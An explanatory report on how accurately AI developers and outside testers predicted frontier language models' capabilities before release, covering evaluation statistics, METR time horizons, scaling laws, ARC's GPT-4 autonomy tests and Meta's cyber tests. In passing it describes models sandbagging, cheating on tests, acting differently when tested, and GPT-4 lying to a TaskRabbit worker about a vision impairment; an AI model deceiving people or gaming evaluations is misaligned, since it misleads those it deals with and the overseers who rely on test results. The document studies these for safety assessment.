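# How well AI developers have predicted what new language models can do before releasing them

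## What a test before release can and cannot establish

Frontier language models are the most capable language models at a given time. They are large programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. They answer questions, and can now also write software, search the web and operate a computer. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Newer models keep surpassing older ones, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary now.

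Language models acquire their abilities through training rather than hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that developers cannot always predict what those abilities will be. Developers therefore test a model before releasing it, above all for abilities that could do great damage, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without people. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Many of these models have now been in use long enough to compare the test results with what users and researchers found later.

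### Who runs the tests

The developer does most of the testing because it has the model first and can run versions that outsiders seldom see. Some outside groups also get early access. METR, a research non-profit that measures how much work models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside assessors to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

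The U.S. government also tests models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both agreements continue on renegotiated terms. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models and also wrote Inspect, open-source evaluation software that METR (2026) describes as widely adopted.

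### From a score to a decision

Most large developers have a written safety policy, which usually sets capability thresholds. If a model reaches a given level of ability, the company must apply the stronger safeguards set for that level. Anthropic (2026), which published its first policy in September 2023, describes this principle as "if-then". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

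Developers describe the thresholds in fairly broad words. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has had two levels, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open new routes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework that sets these levels.

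*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice, describes how developers test whether a model has reached a threshold. They tend to begin with cheap tests. If the new model scores consistently below an older one that the company already considers safe, testing may end there. Otherwise testers look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker would need and lack, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. The most expensive option is an uplift trial, which simulates a good part of the attack. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for the real steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

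After two and a half years of such tests, Anthropic was less confident than it had been. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but no test could show whether they had passed it. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

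### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is how it tends to behave. A model that can write a working cyberattack but refuses 99 in 100 requests for one has the full capability and a low propensity to provide one.

Most thresholds concern capability, because a determined misuser will look for a way around a model's refusals. Testers therefore like to have a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. With the ordinary version, they may count a refusal as a failure, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

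Propensity is how often a model behaves a certain way across situations, and measuring it requires different evidence from measuring capability. A test of propensity is informative only to the extent that its situations resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. A model's propensity might also distort measurements of its capability if it sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose.

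### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, whatever the results of later tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. The bound holds only if the success is genuine. Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it or breaking its rules (cheating, also called reward hacking), and sometimes the answers were in their training data. The bound also applies only to the tested task, so it doesn't establish how well the skill carries over to a well-defended company network.

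A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, or it may have failed because the prompt was poor, a tool was broken, or the computing budget ran out. It may also have refused the task, deliberately underperformed, or failed by chance.

Bad luck is the part that yields to arithmetic. Let $p$ be the model's true chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of failures would have had only a 5% chance of happening. For 50 attempts:

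$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So a model that fails 50 times out of 50 may still have a true success rate of about 6%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts.)

If a model shows an ability once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 50 attempts will miss it about 95% of the time, since $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$. Having a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 attempts. In a million attempts after release, it will appear about 1,000 times. How alarming that is depends on the task. One success in 1,000 may be enough for an attacker who can see at once whether an exploit worked and can easily retry, but a novice with 1,000 laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, has no easy way to tell which one it is.

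Real attempts are seldom independent, so a set of failures usually establishes less than it would if they were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always fails adds almost no information. In the extreme case, where the task alone determines the outcome, 50 failures spread over ten tasks amount to ten observations, and the upper bound on the model's success rate rises from 6% to 26%.

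All of this assumes that the test conditions stay fixed. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to try to bring out a model's best performance. Better elicitation can raise $p$, and testers cannot discover this by repeating a test with the same weak set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers brought out and what the model could have shown. It has been large in some cases, including Meta's cyber tests.

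Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to know that they have drawn out everything it can do. That seems strictly correct, but a release decision does not always require an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, for misuse, testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers with a helpful-only version, the ability to train it further and plenty of computing power may well be better than an amateur. They have no such advantage over a state agency, or over anyone once the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) have leaked.

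A rule-out evaluation is a test chosen so that failing it is evidence that a model is below a threshold. Testers usually choose a task that is easier than the feared attack and necessary to it, hoping that a model which fails the task cannot carry out the attack. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that the easier ability will appear first, or early enough to serve as a warning. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, bringing out more of its abilities than human attackers could is no longer the right standard for testers, because the model might use abilities that they never managed to bring out.

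### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's success rate depends on how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which instead expresses performance in human working time, as how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by paying professionals to do its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recording how long they take. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the current set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each, but that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

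Next the model attempts every task, six times over, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Software and human reviewers then look for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With $p(t)$ for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the formula is

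$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The fit gives $\alpha$, which reflects how capable the model is, and $\beta$, which determines how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and $\beta = 0.6$ (illustrative numbers) would have a 35% chance of success on a four-hour task, which is one doubling longer, and an 86% chance on a 15-minute task. Its horizon would be about 24 minutes at 80% reliability, compared with two hours at 50%. Real models have looked similar. Bengio and colleagues give horizons of just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for the best systems of late 2025.

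A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon covers only self-contained tasks that a program can score, not all work that takes two hours. The human times are those of a competent newcomer who lacks an employee's background knowledge.

The time-horizon figures also have weaknesses that matter when comparing a forecast with a later measurement. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. As models approach success on all of the tasks (saturation), the fitted number depends more on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a forecast error of that size is little evidence that the forecast was bad. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI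 as the time they take humans rises from about two to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### The evaluation gap

Even a careful measurement may be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The elicitation gap is narrower and concerns only how well a test brought out what the model could do.

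Tests before release have three limits. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one experiment, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Finally, no set of tests can cover every way in which a model will fail; for example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was once enough to get around some models' refusals.

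Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. When Bengio and colleagues discuss usefulness, the tests mostly overstate it, as with an agent whose code ran correctly but needed a good deal of human repair before anyone could use it in a real project. When they discuss danger, they worry mostly that a test has missed something. Saying only that evaluations are unreliable leaves out which way they err, which is what matters for a release decision.

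### How to judge a test afterwards

To judge an assessment, readers need to know what the developer or outside tester measured or predicted, and what people found later. Comparing the two shows the direction and size of any error, and sometimes its cause, which may be weak elicitation, too few attempts, the wrong tasks, a saturated test, or a model that recognised the test. Readers also need to know whether the original claim was a measurement of a finished model or a forecast about one that did not yet exist, because a forecaster has no model to test. The assessment then has one of five outcomes.

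- Correct: the later findings agree with the claim, within whatever uncertainty its makers stated.
- Underestimate: the model could do more, or did the thing in question more often, than they had said.
- Overestimate: it could do less, or did it less often.
- No usable measurement: testers ran the test, but the result supports no conclusion either way.
- Never tested: nobody looked for the ability or behaviour before release.

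It is sometimes hard to judge a test before release by what happens afterwards. Developers keep training models and giving them better tools after release, so a stronger result later may come from a system that the original testers never had. If a company blocks dangerous requests and no attack follows, we learn almost nothing about what the model could have done without those safeguards. And a company that adds safeguards because it could not rule out a danger has not predicted that the danger is real, so the absence of harm afterwards does not prove the company wrong.

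## GPT-3 to GPT-4: predictable training loss, unpredicted skills

Developers were forecasting the performance of language models before any developer had set a capability threshold. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI and its competitors learned to use much smaller and cheaper models to predict a larger model's training loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. They were far less successful at predicting which skills a model with a given loss would have. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now obsolete, and harder tests have replaced most of the tests from those years, but researchers still disagree about how well anyone can forecast a model's skills from its size.

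### What the loss measures

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, and a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

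This average loss falls very regularly as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula that describes the decline. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares computing power, training text and parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If a developer increases all three in proportion, the loss falls predictably, but too little of one limits the gain from the others. A company could therefore estimate roughly what loss an expensive training run would reach before paying for it, which made large investments less risky.

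Particular skills improved much less regularly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion model scored 60%.

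The loss can fall smoothly while a skill improves suddenly, because the loss is an average over all the text and each skill contributes little to it. Arithmetic problems make up a tiny share of that text, so a model can go from failing almost all of them to solving most of them with hardly any effect on its overall loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

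"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also describes a kind of surprise that has little to do with a model's size. People can type anything into a language model, so a skill may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it in the right way. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

### Skills that users found after release

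In the spring of 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues took text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI's customers could already use, and started its answer with "Let's think step by step." The model wrote out some reasoning, and a second prompt then asked for the final answer. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reports that the model's score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The phrase also worked on Google's PaLM, but it did not help with common-sense questions.

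The text-davinci-002 model itself had not changed. Other prompts moved its scores further. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a program that automatically searches for better phrases. The program found one that scored a few points higher than the original.

| What the model saw | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
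| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| The question and a phrase from the automatic search | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Eight solved examples with written-out reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

A tester who only asked the questions would have reported that the model could hardly do multi-step arithmetic, underestimating its performance by a factor of more than four. This is an elicitation gap. Later gaps, such as the one in Meta's cyber tests, involved more dangerous skills than school mathematics. The prompting phrase is now out of date because developers train models to reason before they answer.

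Within days of OpenAI releasing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, in September 2023, users found that it played chess roughly like a skilled human. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it the moves so far in standard chess notation, under a header naming two of the best players in history, and played whatever move it wrote next. It made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. GPT-4, the more advanced model, could not finish a game against him without making several illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had put ChatGPT's rating at about 1000. A later update to the essay put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000 with the right prompt.

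The skill was fragile, as the model solved only half as many puzzles when Carlini presented the same positions as the result of bizarre but legal moves. It may have come from the training data. Willison (2024) cites a later OpenAI paper, according to which GPT-4's training text included recorded chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. If the GPT-3.5 models were trained on similar data, OpenAI itself had supplied the source of the skill. Further training for conversation seems to have obscured the skill, since OpenAI's chat models played much worse. *Rauno's Shortform* suggests that better prompting might reduce that difference.

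OpenAI probably never tested the model's chess before release, though a test that the company kept to itself would look the same from outside.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made before GPT-4 had finished training, one of its loss and one of its success at writing short programs. OpenAI extrapolated both from small models trained by similar methods. The models used for the loss forecast were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and those used for the programming forecast with at most a thousandth.

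For the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the computing power that goes into training. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as $C$ grows. The constant $c$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much computing power a developer spent, because text is never perfectly predictable. With $b = -0.1$ (an illustrative number), 10,000 times as much computing power would shrink the first term to 40% of its size and leave $c$ as it was.

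OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

A loss on code does not tell anyone which programs a model can write. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and OpenAI found that it approximately followed

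$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. If the left side equals 1, the geometric mean of the pass rates is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. With $k = 0.2$ (again illustrative), a thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the left side from 1 to 0.25 and raise the geometric mean to 78%.

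OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Both forecasts were essentially correct, but the coding forecast could only use problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates. The method therefore works for skills that small models already show occasionally, but it has no data to extrapolate from for skills they never show, the kind that most worries safety testers. The forecasts also did not cover anything like the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 scored in the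 top 10%.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 did well on a task called "hindsight neglect", where extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted a poor score. In this task, a model is told how a bet turned out and must judge whether the bet was sensible given the odds. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a research competition that had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

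OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. Outsiders cannot verify when OpenAI made the GPT-4 forecasts, because it published them with the results.

### ARC Evals' test of GPT-4

OpenAI relied on testing to assess dangerous abilities. It gave early access to ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. The team tested whether GPT-4 could sustain itself without people by making money, renting servers and setting up copies of itself. It connected GPT-4 to a program that carried out the model's commands, then assigned tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person or installing another language model on a new server.

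In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that a person acted as the model's browser and followed its instructions because the team had no good way to connect it to the web. She thought this made little difference to the conclusions, because other people were already building tools to connect models to the web.

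ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but OpenAI acknowledged limits to this result. ARC had tested early versions, and the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. ARC had also been unable to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on such tasks. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by ARC, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

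The team published a fuller test that December in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It built four agents, each a language model with a program that let it act on a computer. Two used the released GPT-4, one an early version of GPT-4, and one Anthropic's Claude. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file to carrying out a full phishing attack. The team chose tasks it thought were easier than surviving without human help, which makes this an early rule-out evaluation. If an agent refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, because the team was measuring ability, not willingness.

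Between them, the agents completed four of the twelve tasks. None managed to set up a usable Bitcoin wallet. In one phishing attempt, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that all four agents were far from being able to survive on their own, and that casual users who could not fine-tune the models were very unlikely to bring them close to that ability.

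That conclusion was probably right, judging by how the agents failed. They got stuck in loops, invented results and misread error messages on tasks much easier than the feared one. The number of failures is weaker evidence, because each agent tried each task only once, and a single failure is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%.

The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early, pre-release version, so testing the early version somewhat underestimated what the released model could do. Kinniment and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from OpenAI's additional training, although that training had aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness rather than autonomy. The early version could also take in less text at a time, which may explain some of the difference.

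"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" warned that its results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. METR has since evaluated many later models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its time horizons are a much finer measure than the number of tasks completed out of twelve.

### Do skills really appear suddenly?

Kinniment and colleagues did not try to forecast how larger models would perform, partly because they knew of no evidence that performance on tasks like theirs improves continuously with scale. By then, researchers were arguing about whether skills ever appear suddenly.

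*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. One was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested a different one, but Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. Prompting techniques could be emergent too. Having one Google model write out its reasoning only began to help at around 100 billion parameters, so someone testing smaller versions would have had good reason to discard the technique.

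In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

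| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time would most likely answer none correctly, and the tester would record the skill as absent. Partial credit, or many more questions, would have shown the improvement much earlier.

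Wei and colleagues had anticipated this argument and had an answer to part of it. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but they had also found jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. On six tasks they also measured the loss, which fell in small models whose scores were still at chance. They could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

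Later work has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, rose sharply only after the training loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with continuous scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval puzzle that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers. The choice of metric cannot explain that result, though it is unclear how many practical skills work like the puzzle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

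Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous jumps. This offers limited reassurance for a release decision, because much of what matters outside a test is also all-or-nothing. For example, a ten-step attack that fails at step nine has failed. Testers can use the smooth progress underlying a jump as a warning only if they measure it in advance and know how it translates into complete successes.

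Predicting test scores from training loss is difficult even for multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the steps from one to the other in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. A model assigns probability to every possible continuation, including many that aren't listed as options, but the test compares only the options and marks the question correct if the right one has the highest probability. For example, a small model might give the right option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 5% and 6%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option more than twice the probability that the small model does.

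On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose with computing power, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When the score also took the wrong options into account, only 40% of the questions showed a correlation that strong. The 2023 paper's remedy, a continuous score, did not restore predictability. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

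### Forecasting scores from computing power by 2026

To get around the problem, some researchers forecast in two steps, from computing power to loss and then from loss to score, while others pick out the groups of questions on which progress is predictable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of computing power after applying the best current methods of further training.

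Researchers gathered results from about 7,000 model versions, dating from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against computing power, placed so that 98% of models should fall below it. They then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period held for models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve held, with the share of newer models below it staying within two percentage points of 98%.

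Predictions failed most clearly in mathematics. Newer models kept scoring above the predicted curve because developers were getting much more out of the same resources. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on size alone would have missed nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

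Progress in mathematics had already surprised specialists in 2024. That November, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard problems on which the available models scored 2%. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Epoch's director called this "far better than our team expected so soon after release".

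Even the four stable curves help only modestly in deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release. Zhang and colleagues checked them within the range of computing power that earlier models had covered, but frontier developers often need to extrapolate beyond it. The curves also describe what the best developers can achieve, not how a particular model will perform, and none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can carry out an attack. When the trend broke in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found the jump by testing the model before general release.

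## Meta's cyber tests and the size of the elicitation gap

In April 2024, the month it released Llama 3, Meta published a set of security tests for language models. Some measured whether a model could exploit a flawed program, and the models did badly. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Two months later, security researchers at Google ran some of the same tests with better tools and more attempts, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

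### What Meta tested

Meta's puzzles were short programs, mostly generated at random so that no model could have memorised them. Each had at least one known solution, an input that would make the program misbehave. Some required a string that met conditions hidden in the code, and others required text that would make a program alter its own database (SQL injection). The rest involved mistakes in how a program handles memory.

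The buffer overflow puzzles belong to this last group. In Meta's published example, the program reserves space for 92 characters and stores a number in memory right after them. It copies the user's input without checking the length, so an input that is too long spills over and changes the number. An answer scores 0.5 if it changes the number at all, and the full 1.0 if the new value is between 8,316 and 8,337.

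Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow and SQL injection tests, though GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% on SQL injection. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that models that were better at coding scored higher, and they expected further improvement.

The weakness was in how Meta ran the tests. The model received the source code and had to answer in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning. It could not run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. Meta queried each model several times but averaged the scores, so one success among several failures counted for little. Almost no human expert works this way, and researchers had known since 2022 that writing out its reasoning could multiply a model's score in arithmetic.

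### What Project Naptime changed

Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, had been building Naptime since mid-2023. The system let a model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger for watching the target program run (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). When the model reported success, Naptime automatically checked whether the attack had worked. The model had up to 20 separate attempts at each puzzle, with up to 16 steps per attempt, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

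| Puzzles | Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
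| Memory corruption | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

(These are Project Zero's own runs. Meta's published buffer overflow score for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.05. The memory corruption runs all used a more reliable crash detector than Meta's, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32.)

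The gains came from different changes on the two sets of puzzles. On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, all of it from half-credit answers, but 0.71 on a single attempt with Naptime. On memory corruption, Naptime barely helped on a single attempt, and most of the gain came from allowing more attempts.

The new scores were also flawed, because some of the memory corruption puzzles contained an accidental shortcut, a check that crashed the program whenever it encountered an unexpected character. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score dropped from 0.76 to 0.55.

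A perfect score did not make GPT-4 Turbo a dangerous hacker. Every puzzle was guaranteed to contain a flaw, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program. Much of real security research is finding where to look in a large, complicated system. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work.

Meta's conclusion was therefore probably right at the time, but its test could not support it, because the same set-up gave a score of 5% to a model that could solve every puzzle. How much Meta underestimated Llama 3 is unknown, because Project Zero tested only models it knew were good with tools. The underestimate may have been small, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflows.

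The right answer soon changed. By November 2024, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an unreported flaw in the database program SQLite, early enough for a fix before the affected version came out. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, notes that Big Sleep was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four models in the table. The team was again cautious. In remarks that Hasnain quotes under the same title, it judged that a fuzzer (a program that feeds software many odd inputs) made for that target would probably have been at least as effective.

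### Anthropic's 0.21 and METR's 0.51

A similar discrepancy appeared in 2025, this time in a developer's own safety assessment. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports results on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, which Anthropic described as well below human performance.

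*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) compared that result with earlier scores for the previous model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had got 0.21 from that model, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. Switching from Anthropic's set-up to METR's raised the score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 gained by moving to the newer model.

It is less clear than in Meta's case that elicitation explains the difference. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. It had also made some effort to improve the model's performance by giving it tools, studying its failures and rewriting the prompts to address them. But Anthropic did not say how much of the gap was due to infrastructure, so readers can't tell whether the score of 0.24 reflects the model's ability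 or the test set-up.

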